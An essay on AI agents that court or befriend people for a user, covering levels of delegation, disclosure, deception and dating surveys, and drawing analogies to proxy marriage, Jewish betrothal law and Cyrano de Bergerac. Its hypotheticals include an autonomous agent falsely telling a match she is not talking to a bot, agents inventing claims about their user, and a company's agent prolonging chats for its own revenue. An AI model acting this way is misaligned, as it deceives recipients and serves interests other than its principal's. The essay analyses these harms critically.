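# AI agents that court and befriend people on a user's behalf: consent, disclosure and deception

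## Who is involved, and how much an agent can take over

People now use AI systems to write, and sometimes send, messages to court a partner, keep up a friendship or apologise after a quarrel. The recipient often does not know that software wrote any of it. Go-betweens and hired letter writers did similar work for centuries. In ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), a dating coach calls Anthropic's chatbot Claude "the new Cyrano", after the stage hero who supplies another man's romantic words. But AI help costs almost nothing and can extend to the whole conversation.

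Suppose Owen and Katie match on Hinge, a dating app. Katie writes that she has just spent a week walking in Wales and that her boots didn't survive it. Owen can't think of a reply, so he copies her message into ChatGPT and asks for something funny. It suggests a line about holding a funeral for the boots, and he pastes it into the app. Katie laughs and asks whether he walks too.

Owen is the principal, the person on whose behalf the courting is done. ChatGPT is the agent, which can be anyone or anything that acts for the principal, whether a human proxy, a hired writer or an AI system. Katie is the recipient, the person Owen is courting, and she has given the agent no instructions. ChatGPT is also a stand-in, because Katie thinks the joke is Owen's own. If he had told her where it came from, ChatGPT would still be his agent but not a stand-in. Scientific American's *So You Fell for a Robot*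 calls what Owen did "chatfishing", by analogy with catfishing, where the whole identity is fake.

### Five levels of delegation

Owen could have handed over less than he did, or a great deal more.

1. Polishing: Owen writes the joke himself and asks the AI system to fix the spelling and shorten it.
2. Drafting: the system writes three replies to Katie, and Owen picks one and pastes it in.
3. Sending after approval: the system reads Katie's message in the app, writes an answer, and sends it when Owen taps "yes".
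4. Sending alone: the system chats with Katie all evening while Owen is at the cinema.
5. Dealing with another agent: Owen's system talks to a system that Katie has set up, and the two report back on whether a date looks worthwhile.

Even level five has been available to consumers. Volar, a dating app that launched in late 2023 and closed in 2024, let people train an AI version of themselves to flirt with another user's AI before the two users met.

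The largest step is from level three to level four. Up to level three, a person can read and stop every message before Katie receives it. At level four, she may confide something to Owen that he never reads. The boundary is less clear in practice, because a user who approves forty messages without looking at them is effectively at level four. Coaching is outside the scale, because if Owen asks a chatbot what Katie meant or where to take her for dinner, none of the chatbot's words reach her.

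### What an agent needs

A pasted message is enough for polishing and drafting. "Wingman" apps such as Rizz and YourMove AI work from a screenshot of the conversation. From level three upwards, the system needs access to the account so that it can read and send messages. It also needs a memory of past chats, so that it doesn't ask Katie the same question about her sister twice, and a description of Owen. Eventually it needs his calendar, because she will ask whether he is free on Thursday.

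In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) worked out in detail how much description it takes to pass as a particular person. They built a system to imitate the paper's lead author in live chat. He supplied 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, taken from six platforms including Tinder and Hinge. He also took a 120-question personality test, described his writing habits, and spent an hour on a 2,400-word autobiography. For each new message, the system searched the archive for the 50 passages most similar to the current conversation and gave them to a language model along with the other material he had supplied. Each reply cost about four cents. The system waited at least ten seconds before answering and displayed its text at 40 words a minute, to look like a man typing.

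Commercial services ask users for less information. Known, a dating app with an AI matchmaker, learns about a user through a voice interview of roughly 15 minutes, according to the South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026). But a language model can make things up when a description lacks detail, and Wellyanto and colleagues had to instruct theirs not to invent biographical details. Falsely saying that a user wants children could do a lot of harm, whereas inventing a pet dog does little.

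People who are not in the conversation also lose some privacy. The lead author had written only 38.9% of the messages in his archive, and the rest came from the nearly 3,000 people he had been writing to. He removed names and sensitive material before using the archive, but someone who connects an assistant to an inbox may never think to do that.

### Deception, disclosure and reliance

Deception means intentionally causing or sustaining a false belief. Owen would deceive Katie by lying if she asked whether he wrote the joke and he said yes. Tech Times UK's *AI Is Changing Dating App Photos* (2026) describes a woman who asked a Hinge match whether his pictures were AI-generated. He answered "nah no AI here", but a reverse-image search then led her to photographs of what appeared to be other men, with his face apparently laid over theirs. Owen could also mislead Katie with a true statement,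 such as "I spent ages on that one" if he spent the time rejecting drafts. A person can also deceive by staying silent when they ought to speak. Katie never asked about the joke, so Owen only stayed silent.

It is hard to decide when Owen should disclose the AI's help. Nobody expects him to mention a spell-checker. But even if Katie believes that half the people on the app use ChatGPT, she can still believe that Owen doesn't, and his silence sustains that belief. One could argue that his silence leaves her with no false belief if she already assumes that opening lines, including his, come from a chatbot. People do seem increasingly to expect AI-written openers. FHM India's *Half of India's singles now let AI check their dating texts* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 8,240 urban singles by the Indian dating app Aisle, in which 88% of respondents in Bengaluru thought such openers were inevitable.

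At level four, the system may make a false statement that Owen never sees. While he is at the cinema, Katie asks whether she is talking to a bot, and the system answers that she isn't. Owen didn't tell that lie himself, but if he set the system up to pass as him, he intended Katie to believe she was talking to him.

Disclosure means telling the recipient that an agent is involved and how much it does. The extent matters because "I get a bit of help with my messages" is honest at level one but misleading at level four.

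This matters because Katie is using the messages as evidence about Owen. She judges from his jokes whether he is funny and from his questions whether he pays attention, then decides what to tell him about herself and whether to spend an evening with him. In some cases, hiding a fact of this kind may even undermine her consent to what follows. She relies on some messages more than others. Among the daters in the ABC News report, Mason Naung, a 25-year-old student, could see the point of using AI for icebreakers but would count its use beyond the first exchanges as a "small red flag". Dani Cohen, 27, would rather get an AI-written farewell than silence. Clara Sullivan, 22, would not reply to someone she knew was sending her AI-written messages.

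The AI is a deal-breaker for Sullivan, because she would have refused had she known about it. Qvist reports in *Næsten fire ud af ti singler har prøvet det* (2026) that Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, surveyed 3,000 British singles, and a third also said they would end a date if they found out that the other person had used AI to write messages.

### How common it is

The longest series of figures on AI use in dating comes from Singles in America, a yearly survey by the dating company Match and researchers at the Kinsey Institute, which studies sex and relationships. In the 13th edition, 6% of daters had used AI in their dating lives, according to Global Dating Insights' *Match Releases 13th Annual ‘Singles in America’ Study*. In the 14th, which Match (2025) released that June, the share was 26%, the figure Scientific American quotes. In the 2026 edition, it was nearly four in ten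 overall and 67% among Generation Z, Tech Times UK reports. That edition surveyed 4,952 single adults aged 18 to 93, according to StudyFinds' *The Surprising Reason 1 In 4 Singles Would Reject Their Perfect Match* (2026). Match Group's British survey found almost the same shares, 39% overall and 66% for Generation Z.

These are poor measures of chatfishing, because they count anyone who has used AI for anything to do with dating. The British survey included people who used it to plan dates, rehearse conversations or check whether somebody else's photographs were real. A February 2026 survey of 1,008 American singles by Arrows, a matchmaking service, comes closer to separating coaching from writing. Global Dating Insights' *Arrows Survey* reports that 54% had used AI in some way. Women were more likely than men to use it for advice and for analysing chats (52% against 39%), while men were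 more likely to have it generate pickup lines (41% against 27%). Aisle's survey asked about outgoing messages directly, and 51.2% of respondents said they run theirs through AI before sending, though that figure doesn't separate spelling checks from complete rewrites.

None of these figures measures how many people kept the help secret. The closest clue is that 24.3% of Aisle's respondents use AI themselves but would be bothered if a match did. Probably few of them tell their matches that they use it.

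The totals also call for some caution because companies that sell dating services paid for or helped run all of these surveys, and several of those companies are building AI features. The results differ in detail too. Arrows found millennials ahead of Generation Z, 58% to 51%, while the youngest adults were well ahead in the Match surveys. I trust the direction of the trend more than any single percentage.

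Support falls as people delegate more to AI. Match Group's *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits* surveyed about 1,000 American singles aged 18 to 39 in spring 2026. In it, 64% could see AI helping their dating journey (a measure of opinion, not use), but only 27% thought it might help them keep a conversation going. In the 2026 Singles in America study, 30% objected to someone using AI for all their conversations. More than a quarter of the British respondents liked the idea of agents that vet each other, but a majority called it unacceptable.

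### Whether the recipient can tell

Disclosure would matter less if Katie could tell ChatGPT's jokes from Owen's, but she probably can't. In the Turing test, the standard measure of this ability, a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. In a 2025 experiment, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had given it a persona to play. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4.5.

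Later tests have removed some of the conditions that made that result look special. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran one in Finnish in May 2026 and let the model, ChatGPT 5.2, write its own role instructions. They expected it to fail because models learn from far less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 picked the machine and three were undecided, which is no better than chance. Many judges took slang and loose grammar as signs of a person, but judgements based on language were wrong more often than right. Judgements based on memories, tastes and feelings were somewhat more accurate, though the judges who made them felt less sure. In Bengaluru, 56% of Aisle's respondents say they can spot AI-written text.

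An agent can pass as a human more easily than it can pass as Owen. Wellyanto and colleagues tested the harder task by asking 20 friends and colleagues of their lead author to chat with two unnamed partners and say which was him. Thirteen of 20 picked him over the system, and 7 of 10 picked the system over a friend pretending to be him. With numbers this small, neither result differs statistically from chance, and the system used an old model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The game also set a topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, to prevent questions about shared memories, which would have revealed the answer at once. But Katie is a new match, so she is a stranger to Owen and has no shared memories to ask about. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a separate project, the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations failed to fool acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

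AI is still easier to detect in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogue were right about 73% of the time. Software can help somewhat with text. The best model in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, picked out the all-human dialogue from a pair in 78% of cases, so if Katie were suspicious and relied on it, she would still be wrong about one time in five.

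Laboratory judges know that a machine is present and are trying to identify it. Katie is thinking about whether she likes Owen, so she will probably notice less. But her conversation may run for weeks and end with the two of them meeting in person, without the agent.

### Four questions for every case

Until then, Katie depends mostly on Owen to tell her, so the first question is who knows that an agent is standing in for someone. In the boots exchange, only Owen knows. With Volar, both users knew because each had trained their own agent.

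A mandate is the principal's specific authorisation of what an agent may do, and towards whom. Owen asked for one joke and got one. If he had told a system to find him a girlfriend, and it had assured Katie that he wanted three children, it would be much harder to say whether he had authorised that claim.

A recipient may rely on a person being involved in some parts of a conversation more than in others. Katie may not care who thought of the funeral for the boots, but she may care a good deal whether anyone read her message about her father's illness.

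How much the system does also affects whether the harm can be undone. Owen can own up to the joke over the first drink, and Katie will have lost very little. But if a system has spent three weeks getting her to confide in it, even if he apologises, she can't take back what she told it.

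## Marriage and betrothal by proxy

In a marriage by proxy, another person takes the place of an absent bride or groom at the wedding and consents in their name. One of the earliest known in the West joined Clovis I, king of the Franks, to Clotilde in 496, and some American soldiers still marry this way. Churches and courts have therefore had a long time to work out what an agent may do in such a personal matter, and what happens when something goes wrong. A proxy acts for the absent person without impersonating them, because the bride can see that the man beside her isn't her fiancé.

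### How the Catholic Church marries an absent person

The Catholic Church's 1983 law book, the *Code of Canon Law*, has some of the most detailed rules on marriage by proxy. Canon 1104 lets the couple be present "either in person or by proxy", and canon 1105 sets the conditions for using a proxy. Under canon 1057, the couple's consent makes the marriage, and "no human power is able to supply this consent", so a proxy can only deliver a decision that the absent person has already made.

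Suppose the joke about the boots went well, and three years later Owen and Katie are engaged. Owen is spending the winter at an Antarctic research station and they don't want to wait to marry, so he asks his brother Tom to take his place at the wedding.

1. Owen prepares a written mandate for Tom to marry Katie in his name. It has to be a "special mandate", which means that it names her. Telling Tom to find him a nice wife would not be enough.
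2. Owen picks Tom himself. Neither Katie nor the priest can choose a proxy for him.
3. Owen signs the mandate. So must the pastor or the ordinary (usually the bishop) of the place where he gives it, or a priest acting for either of them, or at least two witnesses. A document that counts as authentic in civil law will also do.
4. The priest who is to conduct the wedding gets permission from his own local ordinary, except in a case of necessity.
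5. At the wedding, the priest asks for the couple's consent in front of two witnesses. Katie gives hers and Tom gives Owen's. Tom must do this himself, so if he falls ill that morning he can't send a cousin.

Owen can revoke the mandate at any point before Tom speaks. If he revokes it on Tuesday and the wedding is on Wednesday, the marriage is invalid, even if neither Tom nor Katie has heard. The same applies if Owen loses his mental capacity before the wedding. Katie would believe that she was married, and canon law calls such a marriage "putative", meaning that it is invalid but at least one party entered it in good faith. If nobody can prove that Owen revoked in time, the marriage is presumed valid under canon 1060.

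This puts the risk of a late change of heart on Katie, who has done nothing wrong. Commercial law, by contrast, often holds a principal to a bargain his agent made after a secret revocation, if the other side had good reason to think the agent still had authority. The Church can't do the same without giving up canon 1057, because Owen no longer consents by Wednesday and Katie's reliance on him can't take the place of his consent.

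### Deceit about the absent partner

A valid mandate is good evidence that Owen wants to marry Katie, but not of what he is like. That matters most when the couple have never met. In the early twentieth century, Japanese and Korean men who had emigrated to the United States found wives in their home countries through go-betweens and an exchange of photographs, and someone stood in for the groom at the wedding. Between 1907 and 1923, 14,276 Japanese and 951 Korean "picture brides" arrived in Hawaii. Such a bride knew that the man at the ceremony was a proxy, but she could judge the real groom only from a photograph, some family connections and the go-between's word.

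Under canon 1097, Katie's marriage is invalid if she is mistaken about who she is marrying. If she is mistaken only about one of his qualities, the marriage stands, even if that quality was her reason for marrying him, unless she "directly and principally intended" it. She might have done so if she had set out to marry a doctor and Owen mattered to her mainly as one.

Under canon 1098, Katie's marriage is invalid if someone deceived her to get her consent and the lie concerned a quality of her partner that by its nature can gravely disturb married life. Infertility may be one such quality. Sterility doesn't invalidate a marriage under canon 1084, but that rule is subject to canon 1098, so a man who hides his infertility to get a woman to marry him may not have a valid marriage.

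The wording doesn't require the deceiver to be the spouse. If Tom assured Katie that Owen could have children, knowing this was false, on a plain reading the marriage would be invalid even if Owen didn't know what Tom had told her.

Canon 1098 is much narrower than the idea of a deal-breaker that many writers on deception and sexual consent use. AI-written messages are a deal-breaker for Clara Sullivan simply because she refuses to answer them. A church court would also ask what the messages misrepresented about the man and how serious the misrepresentation was. An AI-written joke about boots would hardly disturb a marriage, but years of tender AI-written messages might if they hid the man's lack of interest in his wife.

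### Maximilian of Habsburg and Anne of Brittany

Royal families used proxies because travel was slow and alliances were urgent. On 19 December 1490, Maximilian of Habsburg, the future Holy Roman Emperor, married Anne, Duchess of Brittany, with the nobleman Wolfgang von Polheim standing in for him. On the wedding night, Polheim got into bed with Anne wearing armour that left only his right leg and hand bare, and a sword lay between them. The bare leg stood for the husband's presence, and the armour and sword showed that Polheim was not the husband.

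Anne's marriage to Maximilian collapsed after about a year under diplomatic and military pressure. In December 1491 she married Charles VIII of France, who was already betrothed to Maximilian's daughter Margaret. Maximilian had also married his first wife, Mary of Burgundy, by proxy in 1477, and he married Bianca Maria Sforza the same way in 1493.

Anne knew who Polheim was and whom he represented. He dealt with only one woman and had almost nothing to decide. Anne was relying on Maximilian's rank and power to protect Brittany, so it made no difference to her whether Polheim was charming. The marriage was fairly easy to undo because she and Maximilian had never lived together, although military force played a larger part in ending it than her own wishes did.

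Secrecy caused the trouble in another royal case. In 1530 Ratan Singh II of Mewar, in what is now Rajasthan, secretly married a daughter of the ruler of Amber, with his sword as his proxy. Surajmal, a prince of Bundi who knew nothing about the wedding, then married the same woman and unintentionally gave great offence. A sword works well as a proxy for people who know what it represents, but Surajmal married her believing she was unmarried.

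### Proxy marriages today

Most countries now require both partners to attend their wedding. Exceptions usually arise from war or emigration. France allowed proxy marriages from April 1915, Italy from June 1915 and Belgium from May 1916, so that soldiers at the front could marry women at home. Between 1945 and 1976, 12,000 women in Italy married Italian Australians by proxy and sailed to join them. In 2003 Ekaterina Dmitriev, in Texas, married the cosmonaut Yuri Malenchenko while he was in orbit on the International Space Station.

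A few American states permit a proxy for one partner, and California does so only for deployed military personnel. Montana is the only state that allows a double-proxy marriage, in which both partners are absent and two stand-ins exchange vows on their behalf. At least one partner must be on active military duty or live in Montana.

A Montana proxy wedding looks like the fifth level of delegation, where Owen's system talks to Katie's, except that the couple have already decided they suit each other and their proxies only carry out that decision.

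England and Wales recognise a foreign proxy marriage if it was valid where it took place. In Apt v Apt (1948), a woman in England had appointed a proxy for her wedding in Argentina, and the Court of Appeal upheld the marriage. The judges treated the use of a proxy as part of the form of the ceremony, which Argentine law governed, not as a question of whether she had consented. The rule keeps genuine couples from being married in one country and single in another. It also gives officials less chance to see a couple together, and by 2014 there were reports that people living in Britain were using sham proxy marriages abroad to gain immigration rights.

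### Betrothal through an agent in Jewish law

Betrothal in classical Jewish law, *kiddushin*, is far more binding than an engagement. A man typically gives a woman money or an object worth at least a small coin in front of witnesses, and if she accepts, the two are legally bound. Posen Library's *Betrothal* explains that agents can carry out a betrothal because, like other forms of legal acquisition, it creates a legal relationship.

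Under the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, a man can betroth a woman "by himself or by means of his agent", and a woman can accept in either way (translated in Hadran's *Kiddushin 41*). The Talmud records later rabbis' arguments about this rule. The rabbis held that a person's agent counts legally as the person himself. Rabbi Yehoshua ben Korha derived this principle from the Passover sacrifice, which the Bible tells the whole assembly to slaughter although only one member of each group does it.

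The rabbis asked why the Mishnah mentions acting in person at all if an agent is good enough. Rav Yosef answered that acting in person is better. The Talmud compares this to two sages who prepared for the Sabbath themselves, although they could have left the work to others. One singed an animal's head and the other salted a fish.

Rav, an early Babylonian rabbi, forbade a man to betroth a woman he had not seen. The rule protects the woman from a husband who might later find something about her repulsive and come to hate her, and so break the commandment to love his neighbour as himself.

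The rabbis didn't give the same warning to a woman who used an agent. Reish Lakish quoted a saying that it is better to live as two than alone, and they took it to mean that she would be content with whichever husband her agent accepted. Few people would now accept that assumption, and without it Rav's reason applies equally to her. On the same page, though, Rav (or, by another tradition, Rabbi Elazar) gave weight to a woman's own choice by forbidding a father to betroth his daughter as a child, before she could name the man she wanted.

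Later law codes adopted a compromise. According to My Jewish Learning, the Shulchan Aruch, a sixteenth-century code, lets a man use an agent only if he can't act himself, for example because he lives too far away. That rule would let Owen use an agent from Antarctica but not on Hinge, where he turned to ChatGPT because he couldn't think of a reply.

### The agent who kept the bride

Jewish law allows a broader mandate than canon law, because a man may authorise an agent to betroth any woman, not just a named one. But the agent must follow any precise instructions. If he is sent to betroth a woman in one town and does so in another, there is no betrothal (Hadran, *Kiddushin 59*).

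The same page also covers a man who sends a friend to betroth a particular woman, only for the friend to betroth her to himself. The Mishnah rules that she is betrothed to the friend, as translated in JTS's *Kiddushin 3:1* (2008). The Talmud adds an older teaching, translated in Fuchsberg Center's *Kiddushin, Daf Nun Tet, Part 1*, that "What he did is done", although the friend behaved deceptively.

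The rabbis then had to explain how Ravin, known as "the Pious", could have done this. His son had sent him to betroth a woman on the son's behalf, but Ravin betrothed her to himself. They answered that her family had refused the son and would accept only Ravin. They objected that he should still have told his son first, and replied that he had feared another man would betroth her while he was reporting back.

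In these stories, the friend acting as agent deceives the man who sent him, but not the woman, provided she knows whom she is accepting. According to the study summary *kidushin 3*, the medieval commentators known as Tosafot held that the betrothal is valid even if the friend had mentioned that he came as an agent, as long as she understood that he was now proposing for himself.

An AI agent won't marry Katie itself, but it can still serve someone other than Owen. A dating company earns more if its users keep chatting, so its agent might prolong a conversation that Owen and Katie would both prefer to end. Owen could then make the same complaint as a principal in Hadran's *Kiddushin 42*, who may reject a bad division of an inheritance by telling his agent, "I sent you to act for my benefit".

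The rabbis also disagreed about whether a woman who had appointed an agent to accept a betrothal could cancel the appointment by word alone. Rabbi Yohanan held that she could, while Reish Lakish held that words could not cancel earlier words. The Talmud follows Rabbi Yohanan, so she can withdraw the appointment at any time until the agent acts. If she and her agent accept different men on the same day, the earlier betrothal counts.

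### No agency for wrongdoing

The principle that an agent counts as the person who sent him has a large exception for sins. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Shaliach for an Aveira* ("an agent for a transgression") explains that if Reuven asks Shimon to commit a sin and Shimon does it, Shimon is to blame, not Reuven. The Talmud's reason is a question: when the master and the student give conflicting orders, whose words should one obey? The master is God and the student is the human sender, so Shimon should have refused and can't defend himself by pointing to his instructions.

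This rule is sensible for a human go-between. If Tom lies to Katie because Owen told him to, Tom has still lied. That doesn't make Owen innocent, and most people today would blame both brothers. The rabbis themselves made exceptions to the rule. Under one exception, someone looking after another person's goods is liable if his agent misappropriates them on his orders.

Software is harder to fit in, because it can't pay damages or serve a sentence. If blame passed from Owen to his AI system, Katie would have nobody to hold responsible. A ruling on the same page of Talmud suits her better. A person who sends fire in the hands of a child, or of anyone else the law treats as not responsible, is exempt in a human court but "liable according to the laws of Heaven". If the carrier is competent, the carrier is liable. A modern AI model resembles the competent carrier in that it can recognise a harmful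 request and decline it, but it can't answer for the damage afterwards. Owen chose to send the AI, so he should answer for the lie, and a modern court needn't copy the ancient exemption for the sender.

A more basic obstacle is that the laws of divorce and betrothal do not apply to an AI system. The rabbis ruled that a slave could not accept a bill of divorce on a woman's behalf because those laws did not apply to him. By the same reasoning, an AI system could not act as an agent in a betrothal.

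### Which safeguards could carry over to an AI agent

Proxy marriage is a weak precedent for letting an AI system court someone. Tom speaks a few fixed words after Katie has decided to marry Owen. Nobody expects him to win her over, and she learns nothing about Owen from the way Tom speaks. A system that chats with her all evening does so before she has decided, and she uses its words to make up her mind. The law could let agents create a marriage because marriage is partly a legal status, but an agent can't create affection by signing on someone's behalf.

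Some of the safeguards would still be useful, and disclosure is the easiest to copy. In a Jewish betrothal the agent tells the woman that she is consecrated to a named man, so she hears whom he represents in the sentence that binds her. An AI agent could likewise begin by telling Katie that it is an AI system writing for Owen. She might then stop replying, which would be a real loss for him, but she would make that choice knowing the facts.

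A special mandate could also work for AI agents. Owen could authorise a system to arrange dinner by Friday with Katie and nobody else. AI agents that act without a specific mandate, as on the dating site MoltMatch, are closer to a proxy sent out to find a wife. Tom has nothing to make up when he is told to marry Katie, but a system told to chat to her has to decide how to answer when she asks whether Owen wants children. A mandate for a conversation would therefore have to name Katie and also cover what the system may say about Owen and which questions it must pass back to him.

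The ban on substitutes is still useful, because software often hands part of a job to another program or company. Under a rule like canon 1105, Owen's system couldn't pass Katie's messages to a service he hadn't chosen. The witness requirement is harder to adapt. A stored transcript would be more accurate than two people's memories and would settle any argument about what the system told Katie. But it would also include whatever she wrote about her father's illness, while the witnesses at a wedding hear only a public vow.

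Revocation is easier with software in one respect, because Owen can switch a system off in seconds, while a king could not always reach his envoy in time. But the Church's remedy of declaring that a marriage never existed would not undo a conversation. If Owen loses interest on Tuesday and the system keeps flirting with Katie until Friday, learning later that the last three days were invalid doesn't help her. He would have to stop the system on Tuesday and tell her.

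Rav's rule about seeing the woman first could apply only in part to AI agents. Owen could comply with its wording in five minutes by looking at Katie's profile and reading her messages himself before a system promised her anything. But the rule was meant to ensure that a man could love the woman he betrothed. To serve that purpose, Owen has to spend enough time with Katie to find out whether he likes her, which neither Tom nor a machine can do for him.

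## Hired letter writers, Cyrano de Bergerac and speaking another's words

Unlike a proxy at a wedding, a hired letter writer supplies the words by which a woman will judge his client while she is still deciding whether to accept him. What ChatGPT did with the joke about the boots is much closer to the letter writer's work than to the proxy's.

### The scribes of Plaza Santo Domingo

Public letter writers have worked in Plaza Santo Domingo, in the old centre of Mexico City, for about two hundred years. Few Mexicans could read or write when the country became independent in 1821, and demand for letter writers then soared, according to the Mexico City government's *Portal de Santo Domingo*. People called the scribes *evangelistas*, and the arcade where they sat still carries the name. They drew up official papers and wrote love letters. The Taipei Times reported in 2002 that about 20 were still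 at work. One of them, a third-generation scribe named Enrique, charged around 20 pesos (two US dollars) for a simple letter and 30 pesos for a love letter.

In the nineteenth century, a woman who received a love letter written by a scribe could often assume that her suitor had used one, for instance if she knew he couldn't write. If she couldn't read either, she needed someone to read it to her. Nobody had to tell her about the scribe, but she didn't know how much he had contributed. Some clients presumably dictated every line, while others said they were in love and left the rest to the scribe.

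By 2002 that assumption was weaker. The Los Angeles Times' *Scribes Hold the Keys to Hearts, Paperwork* describes a 28-year-old named Jose who had a scribe, Jesus Tenorio, type a letter to his estranged girlfriend. Jose read the draft aloud and liked a suggestion that Tenorio wrote in the margin. Jose had a mobile phone and could have called her, so she had less reason to expect a scribe, although the typed text might have made her wonder. But because Jose read the words and agreed to the addition, this is drafting, the second level of delegation. She may have thought he wrote better than he did, but she was right that he wanted her back.

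A scribe also has his client in front of him. In Nivel's *Love letters from the Santo Domingo Square*, an artist who spent three months writing free love letters in the square describes how the client's presence affects the writing. Tenorio could ask Jose what had gone wrong, or whether he meant what he was about to sign. A chatbot can ask such questions too, but Owen wanted something funny and pasted its first response.

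### The plot of Cyrano de Bergerac

In Rostand's *Cyrano de Bergerac*, a French verse play from 1897, the heroine, Roxane, has no reason to suspect that someone else writes her suitor's letters. Her cousin Cyrano, a soldier and poet, loves her but is sure she could never love him because of his enormous nose. He writes her a love letter because he doesn't dare speak. Before he can give it to her, she tells him that she loves Christian, a handsome recruit she has never spoken to. When Cyrano asks what she would do if Christian turned out to be a fool, she says she would die of it.

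Christian is brave but tongue-tied with women. Cyrano proposes to supply the eloquence while Christian supplies the looks, so that together they make one romantic hero, and he gives Christian the letter he has already written. He says the experiment will amuse him as a poet but doesn't mention that he loves Roxane, so Christian accepts without knowing what his agent wants.

The letters succeed, but Christian tires of borrowed words and tries his own. He tells Roxane that he loves her, she asks him to elaborate, and he can only say it again. Annoyed, she tells him his dullness displeases her as much as ugliness would, and sends him away. That night he stands under her balcony while Cyrano whispers lines for him to repeat. Roxane notices that his words come haltingly, so Cyrano takes over in the dark, speaking softly as Christian, and tells her of the love he has long felt himself. She weeps,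 Christian climbs up to kiss her, and they marry the same evening.

The two men then leave for the siege of Arras. Cyrano risks his life at dawn each day to get letters past the enemy because, as he explains in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, "I promised he should write often." Christian doesn't know that Cyrano writes twice a day. The letters move Roxane so much that she crosses the Spanish lines to reach the camp. She tells Christian that she first loved him for his looks, but now loves only the soul in his letters and would love him even if he were ugly.

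Christian realises that Roxane is describing Cyrano. He insists that Cyrano tell her everything and let her choose between them. Cyrano is about to speak when an enemy shot fatally wounds Christian. Cyrano falsely assures the dying man that he has told Roxane the truth and that she still chose Christian.

Fifteen years later, Roxane is living in a convent, still in mourning, and wears the last letter on a chain next to her heart. Cyrano visits often as a "dear, kind old friend". One evening, hiding a fatal head injury from her, he asks to read the letter and reads it aloud. She notices that it is too dark to read and that he is reciting from memory. He unconvincingly denies having written it, and soon dies. Roxane says that she has loved only one man and has lost him twice.

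Cyrano's role grows during the play. He first drafts letters for Christian, then prompts him line by line, then speaks as him while Christian is present and can still stop him. At Arras, Cyrano sends letters on his own. Christian had authorised letters in his name, but he never agreed to two a day, and by the time he learns of them, his wife has fallen in love with letters he hasn't read.

### Three wrongs done to Roxane

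Roxane is right that her husband, Christian, loves her, but wrong about who feels the particular longing in the letters. That longing is Cyrano's, as is the tear on the last letter. A scribe needn't cause this mistake. Jose's feelings, for example, were his own, whoever chose the words. An AI system can also write about longing that nobody feels. If Roxane had discovered the deception at Arras, she would have learned that Cyrano meant every line, whereas Katie might learn only that Owen had asked for something romantic.

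Roxane also falsely believes that Christian is eloquent. This matters to her, though plenty of wives wouldn't care if a husband who loved them deeply wrote terrible letters. She has said that a fool would be the death of her, and she dismisses Christian as soon as he talks in his own words. Both men know that his lack of eloquence is a deal-breaker for her when they arrange the balcony scene.

The third wrong is that the two men take a choice away from Roxane. She marries Christian without knowing that the voice in the dark was Cyrano's. Christian tries to put this right. He wants her to love him for himself or not at all, and he points out that they married in secret without witnesses, so the marriage could still be dissolved. If Cyrano had told her the truth a few minutes earlier, she could have chosen either man or neither.

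After Christian's death, Cyrano has better reasons for keeping quiet. The truth would hurt a new widow and spoil her memory of her husband. Christian can no longer give his side, and Cyrano would look like a man profiting from his friend's death. Those are decent reasons for waiting a month, perhaps a year, but not for waiting fifteen years while Roxane mourns the author of the letters and he sits beside her telling her the news. By then his looks are hardly an excuse, since she has already said that she would love the writer even if he were ugly.

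Roxane valued the letters as a way of knowing the man she had married, and for that purpose they were useless. One could argue that she still benefited, because she wanted beautiful letters from someone who adored her and she got them. But that argument would also excuse almost any deception that was pleasant enough and was never discovered.

These wrongs can occur separately. If Owen likes Katie and uses ChatGPT to sound wittier, she is mistaken about his wit but not about his interest. She can also be mistaken only about his interest, with no AI involved, if he writes his own messages but is just passing the time. In either case, telling her before the first date would restore her choice, while telling her after a wedding would help much less.

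### Who asserts what

Tenorio typed the words "I love you" in Jose's letter, but Jose is plainly the one who told his girlfriend that he loves her. In Cyrano's case, it is harder to say who told Roxane what.

Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* analyzes what happens when one person states something through another. In March 2017 Barack Obama denied, through his spokesman Kevin Lewis, that he had ordered surveillance of any US citizen. Even if Obama was asleep at the time, the statement committed him as though he had made it in person, and the public could hold him to account if it was false.

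For Ludwig, the principal has to authorise the spokesperson, and the audience has to understand how spokespeople work and know that she speaks for him. He compares the role to a rook in chess. Just as a piece of wood can serve as a rook only because both players accept it as one, a spokesperson can commit a principal only because the listeners accept her as his spokesperson.

Cyrano has Christian's permission at the balcony, but Roxane doesn't know that anyone is speaking for her suitor, so on Ludwig's account Christian asserts nothing through Cyrano. Cyrano's use of "I" supports the same conclusion. Lewis said "neither Barack Obama nor any White House official", and if he had said "neither I", his listeners would have thought he meant himself. By the same rule, Cyrano is talking about himself when he says "I" under the balcony, and what he says is true. Roxane hears a sincere declaration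 of love but attributes it to Christian.

Pasting a message is a simpler case. When Owen reads ChatGPT's line and sends it, he makes the statement himself in borrowed words, much as a president does when reading a speechwriter's text. If the line is "I'd love to meet your sister", he has told Katie that he would love to meet her sister.

The difficulty begins when the system sends messages on its own. Owen hasn't read them, so he isn't asserting them, and Katie hasn't accepted the system as his spokesperson, so it seems that, strictly, nobody has asserted anything. It would be perverse if that excused Owen, because he would then gain by hiding the system from her. Ludwig notes that a speaker gives the audience permission to rely on what he says. Owen set things up so that Katie would believe she had that permission. He should honour what she reasonably relied on, or make up for the damage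 if he can't.

A principal with an open spokesperson can also take back some of what she says. If she has some freedom to choose her own words, as a ghostwriter does, the principal intends only the gist, and he can disavow details he never had in mind or anything that exceeds her instructions. Nobody took the Trump administration to be committed to its spokesman Sean Spicer's remark in 2017 that even Hitler hadn't used chemical weapons. But if the principal knows what she said and lets it stand, people will often assume that he endorses it. Ludwig also describes how this freedom invites abuse, since a spokesperson can mix her own opinions with the official line so that her principal can later drop whatever proves awkward.

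Katie can't make such allowances, because she thinks Owen chose every word. If the system has told her that he wants three children, he can't blame the system's wording without revealing that it exists. If he reads the transcript the next morning and says nothing, he has adopted the claim as his own. If he reveals the system, he will be tempted to say "the AI wrote that" to excuse promises he meant at the time but has since regretted.

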